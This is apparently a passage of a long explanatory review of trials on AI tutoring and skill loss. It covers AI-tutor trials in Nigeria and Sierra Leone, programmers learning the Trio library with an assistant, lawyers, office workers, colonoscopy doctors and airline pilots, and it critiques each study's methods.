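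The worst case is unlikely, because it requires every surplus student to have been a top scorer. Among students who took the test, the programme group had done only slightly better in earlier school exams than the control group, and the main analysis adjusts for the most recent of those exams. Giving more weight to the kinds of students who were often missing lowers the English gain to 0.19 SD, which is probably a fairer estimate than the headline figure.

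The World Bank's analytics team reran the researchers' code and reproduced the paper's results, according to *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025). This rules out computational errors, but not problems with the method or with missing participants.

### A school exam the next day

Students offered the programme also scored 0.21 SD higher on the schools' own English exam at the end of the third term. The exam covered much more than the topics of the twelve sessions, so the gain was not confined to questions written for the trial. This is better evidence than most trials of AI tutors have provided.

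The exam doesn't show whether the gain lasted, though, because it was on July 12, 2024, the day after the last session. Nobody tested the students again after the holidays, and De Simone and colleagues list whether the gains last among the questions for future research. The exam result is also more sensitive to missing students than the English score was. After the same reweighting, it falls to 0.13 SD, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.25.

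The researchers did study how the gains varied with attendance, which averaged 72 percent, and estimate that each session attended added about 0.03 SD. They got this figure essentially by dividing the average gain by the average number of sessions attended, so it isn't independent evidence that the sessions worked. Among students in the programme, those who attended more scored higher, even after adjusting for earlier exam results. But better-off students and those with stronger results attended more, and motivation could explain the rest of the pattern.

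### The chatbot and eighteen extra hours

The programme gave students eighteen more hours of English on curriculum topics, in organised sessions with a trained teacher. The control group got no extra teaching. The trial tested all of this together with the chatbot, so it can't show how much the chatbot contributed.

De Simone and colleagues argue that the extra time alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because human tutoring does little unless it is one-to-one or in very small groups. A rough calculation supports them. Their figures imply that an ordinary school year in Nigeria adds about 0.16 SD. If students normally have 100 hours of English a year, which is only a guess, eighteen more hours of the same teaching would add about 0.03 SD.

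But the sessions differed from ordinary lessons. The teachers had three days of training and a written guide for each session, and the students had volunteered. The test also closely matched the programme's content. Most questions covered English from the curriculum for those weeks, and the rest covered AI and digital skills. An after-school programme in India that De Simone and colleagues cite used adaptive software without a language model and raised scores by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi over four and a half months. Well-organised extra sessions can evidently produce gains of this size without GPT-4.

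To find out what the chatbot added, researchers would need a third group with the same teachers, topics and hours but no AI. De Simone and colleagues propose something close to this, a group tutored one-to-one by teachers. *Learning with Machines* (Chen, 2026) describes a trial that at least keeps the hours equal, with 880 ninth-graders in eight rural Chinese schools. Half the students in an evening study period use a chatbot, and the others study on their own in the same period with a teacher in the room. The trial has no published results yet.

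### Gemini in half of the mathematics lessons

In Sierra Leone the AI lessons replaced ordinary ones, so students with AI spent no more time on mathematics than the others. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial of 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 classes at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes. For eight weeks between October and December 2025, the chosen classes were to spend two of their four weekly mathematics periods, twelve hours in all, on Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that asks questions and gives hints instead of answers. The other classes had their usual lessons.

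Teachers prepared each Gemini lesson by setting its goals and writing the first prompts for students to type. They introduced the topic, put students in pairs at a tablet or computer, held a class discussion and then summarised the main points. In each pair, one student typed while the other took notes and contributed ideas. They swapped roles in the next lesson.

All the teachers had the same one-day training before the researchers assigned the classes, and many taught both treatment and control classes, so better or better-trained teachers are unlikely to explain the result. Some mixing between the groups probably shrank the measured difference. One control-class teacher said in a focus group that he organised extra lessons outside school hours to keep his students up to date.

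The trial still tested Gemini together with a lesson format and on-site support. Control classes did not necessarily work in pairs or follow the four-part lesson, and no group was assigned to do so without Gemini. Each school also had a staff member from EducAid, the charity that ran the trial locally, who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. The researchers accept that Gemini was only one part of what they tested, and write that the teachers' contribution was just as essential.

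### A gain with wide margins

Oxford MeasurEd, an outside company, wrote the mathematics tests that students took before and after the trial, and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Half the questions covered topics taught during the trial, and the rest covered the wider curriculum and earlier grades. The classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others (p = 0.029), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

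The 95 percent interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. In *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025) calculated beforehand that the trial could reliably detect an effect of 0.257 SD or more, almost exactly the effect it found. An estimate below about 0.23 SD would not have been statistically significant, so if the true effect is 0.15 SD, for example, the trial could have reached a significant result only by overestimating it.

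The estimate also depends somewhat on the adjustment for earlier scores. The Gemini classes started 0.17 SD behind the others, so some adjustment is reasonable. Without adjustment, the gain is 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. Comparing how much each group improved gives 0.317 SD.

Students who were ahead at the start gained much more. In the researchers' model, a student one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 SD, and one a standard deviation below it gained about 0.06 SD. Eleven teachers said poor reading made Gemini hard to use, but students' initial reading scores did not predict who gained.

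Grade 8 students also gained about 0.35 SD with Gemini, while grade 7 students did 0.08 SD worse with it. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, so that loss may well be chance, but the gap between the grades is too large to ignore. Grade 8 repeats the topics of grade 7 in more depth, so the older students were partly revising. That would fit with stronger students gaining more, though the trial did not test this explanation. Ghahramani's announcement of the results for Google includes the average gain and the finding that stronger students benefited most, but leaves out the difference between the grades.

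The final test came too soon to measure lasting learning. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public register of economists' trials, lists the lessons as ending on December 8, 2025 and data collection as ending on December 10. Far fewer students were missing than in Nigeria. Of the 1,547 students who took the first test, 124 (8 percent) did not take the final one, and the main analysis covers the remaining 1,423. Students in Gemini classes were about three percentage points more likely to take the final test, a difference too small to matter much.

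### Take-up when the teacher decides

In the Gemini classes, 69 percent of students had at least the twelve hours the researchers had asked for, and the classes averaged about fifteen. Ghahramani contrasts this with the 5 percent problem, but that problem concerns students who choose whether to use a program. In Sierra Leone, teachers used Gemini in compulsory lessons, and the researchers calculated the hours from attendance records. The 69 percent is therefore based on which lessons took place and who attended, and doesn't measure how much each student in a pair did.

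The conversations look better than those with Khanmigo in Tennessee. Students and Gemini exchanged about 113,000 messages, and the share in conversations aimed mainly at getting answers fell from a quarter in the first week to 6 percent in the last. Students sat with a partner, started from prompts their teachers had written, and could use Gemini only in its Guided Learning mode. However, another Google model classified the conversations, and the researchers could not link them to individual students' scores.

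Google reports a larger gain, 0.38 SD, for students who reached twelve hours. The researchers got this figure by assuming that students with fewer hours, even eleven, gained nothing from Gemini. They therefore attributed all of the average gain to the 69 percent who reached twelve hours. Their other estimate, 0.016 SD per hour, gives half as much for twelve hours, 0.19 SD.

Google was testing its own product, as it had in the LearnLM trial in England, but it took some sensible precautions. The team registered its plan in advance, Fab AI led the evaluation, and outside companies wrote the tests and collected the data. The Gates Foundation and Google's charitable arm both contributed funding. But the data are not public, so nobody outside the project can repeat the analysis as others did with the Harvard and Turkish data. Google also has a strong commercial interest in the result. On November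 3, 2026, it announced that it was adding Guided Learning to Google Classroom worldwide (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). Most of those classrooms will have no extra staff member to keep the devices working, and their teachers may not plan lessons around the tool.

### Turning a gain into years of learning

De Simone and colleagues equate the Nigerian gains to one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. Ghahramani describes the Sierra Leone gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of progress in eight weeks. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, wrote that students could make "years' worth of academic progress in just weeks".

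The conversion is a single division:

years of learning = effect size / gain in an ordinary school year

Dividing Nigeria's English gain of 0.238 SD by an annual gain of 0.16 SD gives about 1.5 years of learning. The result depends heavily on the annual gain used, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Ghahramani's range implies that students in poorer countries gain between 0.15 and 0.21 SD a year. The table applies three annual rates to the same Nigerian gain.

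| Assumed gain in a school year | Source of the rate | Years of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 SD | Ordinary schooling in Nigeria, implied by De Simone and colleagues | 1.5 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 SD | High-performing school systems, used for the Taipei Python course | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| About 0.8 SD | High-quality schooling, implied by another calculation of De Simone and colleagues | 0.3 |

The less students learn in an ordinary year, the more years of schooling the same gain equals. On a test with an SD of 20 points, 0.238 SD is just under 5 points. If students gain only 3 points in a year of school, that is about a year and a half of learning. The figure in years therefore depends as much on how little the schools teach as on how much the programme taught.

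The division also compares different things. The numerator comes from a test taken within days of the sessions, with many questions on exactly what the lessons covered, while the denominator is meant to represent a whole year's progress, including what students forgot along the way. The Nigerian students answered somewhat more questions correctly than classmates who had not had the sessions, but nobody showed that they knew the English they would otherwise have learned a year and a half later.

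Converting a gain into years also hides its uncertainty. At Google's conversion rates, the interval for Sierra Leone runs from about an eighth of a year to more than three years.

De Simone and colleagues' own projection shows how far the method can go wrong. They multiply 0.031 SD per session by the 72 sessions of a full school year and predict a gain of 2.23 SD, more than Bloom claimed for one-to-one human tutoring. By their conversion, students would learn about fourteen years of English in one year. They give lower figures for students who miss sessions, but even the lowest, 1.2 SD, would equal nearly eight years.

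They also use the link between test scores and earnings in Kenya to estimate that the English gain will earn each participant an extra $7,767 to $12,517 over a lifetime, in today's money. That is roughly 160 to 260 times the cost of the six-week programme, which was about $48 per student. The estimate assumes that a gain measured within a day or so of the last session will raise wages for forty years.

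## Programmers learning a new library with AI help

That projection assumes that what people learn with AI carries over into paid work. But adults learn much of their trade by doing tasks they have to finish anyway, and an AI assistant can now finish many of those tasks for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how this affects learning by giving 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar library. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o, and that half did much worse on a quiz without AI a few minutes later.

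### What the programmers had to learn

A library is a collection of ready-made code that programmers can use in their own programs. Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program runs other code while it waits for something slow. If a program downloads three files that take two seconds each, downloading them one after another takes six seconds, but downloading them at the same time takes little more than two. In Trio, the programmer starts the downloads inside a block called a nursery, and the program stays in that block until all of them have finished.

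The first task was to write a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran. The second was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and got starter code, a short explanation of the relevant Trio concepts, and access to web search. The assistant was in a chat window beside the code. It could read the code and would write the whole solution on request. The participants had all used Python for more than a year and had never used Trio. They were told to work as fast as they could, and each earned a flat $150.

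The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points. Some were about concepts, such as what happens to a parent task when a child task fails and no code handles the error. Others showed a program and asked when each task would start and finish. Debugging questions asked what was wrong with a piece of code, such as a nursery opened incorrectly. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because programmers can easily fix small syntax errors with a web search.

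### Lower scores and little time saved

The programmers with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works and where Shen did the research as a fellow. The gap is 17 percentage points, though most accounts describe it as a 17 percent drop, and the AI group earned about a quarter fewer marks. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the published figures don't quite agree. The effect size is 0.738 SD (p = 0.01), enough to move a programmer from the 50th percentile to about the 23rd.

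The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. The time limit cut off four of the 26 people without AI on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the true saving was probably a little larger. But some people with AI spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to the assistant.

In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was much faster. Screen recordings showed that the group without AI was losing time on ordinary Python syntax, such as formatting text, so the researchers added hints about it for the main trial. The AI group's time advantage then mostly disappeared, which suggests that much of the assistant's help in the pilot was with Python and not Trio.

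After the quiz, people without AI rated their own learning higher than people with AI did, and one AI user wrote, "I feel like I got lazy." So the AI group did not share the illusion of the Turkish students who used GPT Base.

### Mistakes that the assistant prevented

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which test the skill that matters most for catching faults in AI-written code, and smallest on the questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, and each kind of question accounts for only a few points.

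They attribute the gap to the errors people ran into while working. The median programmer without AI hit three errors and had to fix them, while the median programmer with AI hit one. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without any errors, ten had the assistant.

Programmers can learn a good deal about Trio from some of these errors. To start a function in a nursery, a programmer has to pass the function itself, as in `nursery.start_soon(fetch, 1)`. Someone used to ordinary Python might write `nursery.start_soon(fetch(1))`, which calls the function first and produces an error message. To fix this, she has to understand the difference between an asynchronous function and the object it returns when called. The quiz tested ideas of this kind. A programmer who pastes in correct code never sees this error, much as the student who copied her factorised quadratics never found out that she didn't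 fully understand signs.

The explanation is plausible, but the trial did not vary how many errors people ran into, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it well. The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them on their own, but scored 65 percent. Two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about that code scored 86 percent.

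### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
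| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the programmers without AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33 percent. These averages are not enough to conclude that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations.

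But people chose how to use the assistant, and their choice may reflect how good they already were. Someone who is lost is more likely to paste in error messages repeatedly, so being lost may partly explain both that pattern and the low score in the last row. Anthropic says its analysis does not establish a causal link between the patterns and learning.

A rough calculation shows that the table is weak evidence that how people used the assistant affected how much they learned. The quiz scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. If a group with that spread is split into its better and worse halves, the halves will average about 33 points apart. The top and bottom halves of the table are 36 points apart, so the patterns separate people about as sharply as ranking them by quiz score would. The table would look much the same if the assistant had lowered everyone's score by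 about 17 points and the stronger programmers had asked better questions. In that case even the people in the first three rows scored lower than equally strong programmers without AI, who would have averaged over 80 percent.

The experiments that steered learners towards asking for help are better evidence here, and one result from the Trio trial is consistent with them. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it, so extra time at the keyboard does not seem to matter.

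### How far to trust the result

With 26 people in each group, the trial estimated a loss of 0.74 SD, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. An estimate below about 0.56 SD would not have been statistically significant, so this trial, like the one in Sierra Leone, could have detected a smaller true loss only by overestimating it. The pilot estimated a loss of 1.7 SD, more than twice the final estimate. A repeat of the trial could easily find a loss half as large as 0.74 SD.

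The two groups were not perfectly matched either. On a short test of asynchronous programming before the trial, six people in the control group got full marks, compared with three in the AI group. The researchers' adjusted estimate, 0.725 SD, accounts for how fast people did a warm-up exercise but not for this difference. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, yet 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The control group scored higher at every level of experience, so general experience evidently did not protect people who were new to Trio.

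The session took about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure lasting learning. Participants also had little reason to learn. They knew a quiz was coming, but they had been told to hurry and, as in the fractions experiments, their pay did not depend on their scores.

Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which write and run code with much less input from the programmer, to do more harm than the chat assistant in their trial did. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody in the trial used a coding agent.

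Anthropic sells coding tools, and its reviewers approved the study. The finding does little to promote such tools, although the paper and the company's summary both mention learning modes meant to reduce the problem, including one in Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers registered their plan and marking scheme in advance and published their notes on the recordings.

The researchers also took more care than most to keep AI out of the control group. In the first pilot, 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent did so in the second, despite stricter warnings. They then switched to another recruitment site and checked everyone's screen recordings. Online experiments without such checks may understate the effects of AI, good or bad.

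### Patent lawyers after three months

A much longer trial found the opposite for some professionals. MIT economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Park (2026) describes the design in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of their working paper. The researchers randomly gave 90 lawyers a writing assistant called InFlow, which could rewrite passages, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies, while another 43 lawyers worked without generative AI.

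The lawyers drafted part of a patent for a fictional product after about ten days and again after about 90, and those with access to InFlow could use it both times. Lawyers from another firm marked the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Access to InFlow raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations the first time and 0.38 the second, and lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained the most.

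At 90 days, everyone also reviewed a faulty draft without AI, correcting mistakes such as the words "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow a patent's protection. The lawyers who had been using InFlow did 0.32 SD better overall, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter. Senior lawyers gained 0.45 SD, but juniors showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a post by Autor and Tanya Rodchenko, reports more strong scores and more weak scores among the juniors.

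Autor told Fortune that AI had proved "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only lawyers with a solid foundation had improved their own skills (Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). The evidence for a difference between seniors and juniors is thin, because only 91 lawyers completed the review and 24 of them were juniors, 17 with AI and seven without. Going by group sizes alone, the margin of error is about ±0.9 SD for juniors and ±0.5 SD for seniors. The trial could have missed a gain among juniors as large as the seniors', or a substantial loss.

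Some of the seniors' gain may also have come from familiarity with AI-written text rather than better judgment, since AI wrote the faulty draft and the lawyers with InFlow had spent three months reading such text. Drafting and review shared a single four-hour limit at the 90-day point, so lawyers who drafted faster with AI may have had more time left for the review. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), includes a planned review in the first round too. The summary lists only the one at the end, so there seems to be no earlier score to show whether the groups started at the same level.

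Google paid for the trial, supplied the tool and employed six of the seven authors, and all 11 firms draft patents for the company. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) also points out that three months is too short to show effects on a career.

Another trial suggests that beginners in law can benefit as well. According to Midwest Frontier AI, four University of Minnesota professors compared about 100 law students who used Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the start of a legal analysis or only to edit it at the end. The students who used it from the start did better later, when they had no AI, as Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, explains in the podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Both groups used AI, so the trial can't show whether either approach is better than not using it.

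### An email to the boss

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested 1,174 adults in Argentina on an ordinary office task. Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a business, such as a cafeteria, with a short report containing a table and a graph. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution, and some could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone had to state the cause of the problem again and answer two multiple-choice questions about the report, this time without the assistant. Participants could earn up to about $18 for better answers on both parts.

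With AI, people who had completed none or less than half of a college-level course improved their emails by 1.24 SD, and people with more education improved theirs by 0.83 SD. The assistant closed about three-quarters of the gap between the two groups. On the follow-up questions, the less educated people who had used AI still scored 0.17 SD higher than similar people who had not. The more educated people who had used AI scored 0.07 SD higher than similar people who had not, but this difference was not statistically significant.

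This shows that the assistant did no detectable harm, but it is weak evidence about skill. The whole gain came from the question about the cause of the problem. People whose assistant had found the cause only had to remember it for a few minutes, while people who had worked alone and missed it could not state it afterwards. Cruces and colleagues write of gains that "carry over" and avoid calling them learning, because nobody had to solve a new problem.

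Among people who got a lot of help from the assistant, those who spent longer than the median time on the task scored 0.67 SD higher on the follow-up than those who spent less, although their emails were about equally good. People chose how long to spend, so conscientiousness could explain some of the difference. Still, an employer could not have told from the emails which group understood the problem better.

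### Why the unaided results differ

The table sets the three trials side by side.

| People | Number tested without AI | What the unaided test asked | Effect of earlier AI use (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers new to Trio | 52 | Explain, read and debug Trio code | −0.74 |
| Senior patent lawyers | 67 | Correct a faulty draft | +0.45 |
| Junior patent lawyers | 24 | Correct a faulty draft | About 0 |
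| Adults with less education | 520 | Recall the cause of a problem just analysed | +0.17 |
| Adults with more education | 654 | Recall the cause of a problem just analysed | +0.07 |

The first three rows fit Autor's account that people need a foundation before AI can improve their skills. Senior lawyers already knew what a good patent looks like, so they could judge the tool's suggestions and perhaps learn from them. Even the experienced programmers had no such knowledge of Trio. But the Argentine results lean against this account, since people with less education gained slightly more, though the difference was not significant.

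The difference between the tests probably matters at least as much. An assistant can tell someone why a cafeteria is losing customers, and she can repeat the explanation. It can also tell a programmer what a nursery is, but finding a fault in unfamiliar code takes practice, and the assistant had done much of that practice for her. The lawyers don't fit either case neatly, because they could use the tool on real work for months, and it commented on their drafts as well as writing text for them.

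Rewards may also explain some of the difference. The Argentine participants knew that the follow-up questions would affect their pay, while the programmers' pay was fixed. The lawyers earned their usual hourly rate, but they worked for a client that sends their firms business.

None of the three trials tested people after a period away from AI. The programmers and the Argentine adults took their tests within minutes of using it, and the lawyers took theirs at the end of three months of using it in their daily work.

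## Doctors and pilots whose skills go unused

The programmers who did badly on the Trio quiz had never used the library, so they had no skill with it to lose. Experienced doctors and airline pilots already have skills they could lose, and many now work with machines that do part of the job. Researchers have tested both groups with the machines switched off, though these were image-recognition programs and autopilots, not chatbots.

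### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection programs mark suspected growths on the live video.

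*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI program in late 2021 for a randomized trial. Once introduced, the program switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

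Before the AI program was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent), a drop of about 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (interval 0.53 to 0.89), which would lower a 28.4 percent chance to about 21.5 percent.

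The detection rate fell at all four centres. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, no better than before they started using it. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. But these are rare, so the study could have missed a rise or fall of almost half.

### Other changes that winter

The trial randomly assigned days to AI or no AI, but the main comparison is between two periods, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

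Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the UK's Science Media Centre that the heavier workload, rather than AI, might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and some of the extra ones probably replaced screening colonoscopies that the earlier count of 795 had left out. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the study's count did.

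The change in patients is harder to rule out as an explanation. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

The drop was also very uneven. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5 percent to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4, which was not a statistically significant change. The women did about a quarter of the later procedures but account for roughly two-thirds of the missing detections. Rates also fell furthest at centres where they had started high. Some of those high rates may have been due to luck, which tends not to last. That could explain why rates fell more for some doctors and centres than for others, but not why the average fell, since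 doctors whose early rates were low through bad luck should have improved.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which two groups of doctors would take turns using AI, as the Harvard students took turns with the physics tutor. All the doctors would do some colonoscopies without AI before, during and after each stage. Both groups would experience the same seasons and policy changes, so these could not explain a difference between them.

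A small trial of this kind began in February 2026 at a hospital in Larissa, Greece, according to registry details published by Syfrah (2026). It compares the adenomas each trainee finds with those a supervising expert finds, which largely removes the problem of changing patients. But its ten planned participants are all trainees, so it will show more about gaining the skill than losing it. Results are due in 2027.

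### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The doctors recorded the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because this does not require a laboratory to examine the tissue. The Norwegian and Polish rates are therefore not directly comparable, but the changes in them are informative.

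| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days between AI days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after AI was gone) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after AI was gone) |

The experienced Norwegian doctors neither gained from AI nor clearly lost anything. After the AI was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The trial therefore can't rule out a drop of about 5 percentage points, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

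The less experienced doctors' average in the last phase overstates how much of their gain they kept, because three of them who had started with below-average rates did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. Even if every doctor had kept the same rate as at the start, the group's average would have risen to about 36 percent.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding small adenomas.

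Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years while it used AI in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among the doctors who had started with high rates. Because no group of doctors worked entirely without AI, ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

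*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, raises a different worry about the same data. Doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and the letter suggests that the program may distract doctors with trivial growths. But doctors are much less likely to overlook a cancer than a tiny polyp, so the difference may instead be because sicker patients went to the rooms without AI.

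Evidence from radiology is thinner. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer help. That shows the effect of expecting help, not of having used it for months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after using medical AI in only one study, the Polish one.

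### What Boeing 747 pilots could still do by hand

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they were much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether automation had a similar effect on pilots who flew regularly. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

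Without the autopilot, the pilots kept to their course almost perfectly but made somewhat more errors in speed and altitude. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells pilots how to move the controls.

The pilots had much more trouble without the flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and moves it from one stage of the route to the next. They had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts instead, which none of them still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio correctly, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three went below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

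The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the automatic warnings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off four or more times.

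The study had only 16 volunteers and no earlier test, so it can't show how good these pilots once were. But all of them reported thorough early training in radio navigation, which makes forgetting the most likely explanation. The 1971 study, which tested pilots before and after a break, found the same pattern.

### What regulators require and advise

Federal regulations (eCFR) require American airlines to train every pilot in an advanced simulator to fly by hand at low speed and after losing reliable airspeed readings. Most of Casner's pilots could not handle this second kind of problem.

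In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the Federal Aviation Administration observes that pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing. It recommends, but does not require, that airlines encourage pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and possibly entire flights. It advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them, and leaves the decision to fly by hand to the captain, who has to consider weather, traffic and fatigue.

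The FAA also warns that the required exercises are familiar and repetitive, so passing them may not show how a pilot would cope with something unexpected. Casner's results support this, since pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed.

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2025), is more cautious. It encourages manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights, but wants a careful assessment of the conditions in which pilots may practise on commercial flights. Its advice isn't binding either.

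### How experts lose a skill without noticing

In Bjork and Bjork's terms, an expert's skill has high storage strength, but its retrieval strength falls when she doesn't use it. She may relearn it quickly but be unable to use it in the few minutes when she needs it. This fits the pilots' trouble with navigation. Pilots seem to remember how to handle the controls once they have learned it well, but keeping track of a flight, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work," requires them to remember the next step and update a mental picture of where they are.

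Automation does not have to take this practice away, since pilots are supposed to check the computer's work as it goes. The researchers asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the computer on and 5 percent of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The study had 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Less capable pilots may also simply be less attentive. Still, the result fits the idea that pilots who follow along keep the skill.

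Disuse explains the Polish result less well. The doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, only 18 percent fewer than in the first, so they were hardly out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the program and grew less focused and less motivated without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. A habit of searching less carefully could form within weeks, carry over to colonoscopies without AI, and fade after the program was removed, which would also fit the Norwegian result. But the Polish researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not test this.

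An individual doctor would have had little chance of noticing the decline. The 19 doctors averaged 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the second period. A doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old rate and seven or eight at the new one, and chance alone often produces a difference of two or three. Doctors also get no immediate sign that they have missed an adenoma, because the patient goes home apparently healthy and any cancer appears years later.

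A large American study shows how hard it is for doctors to notice changes in their own detection rates. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 randomly chosen Veterans Health Administration facilities that received AI devices with 97 that did not. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others. Yet 40 percent of the doctors surveyed at the facilities with AI thought it had made no difference to their rate, which was probably not true for all of them.

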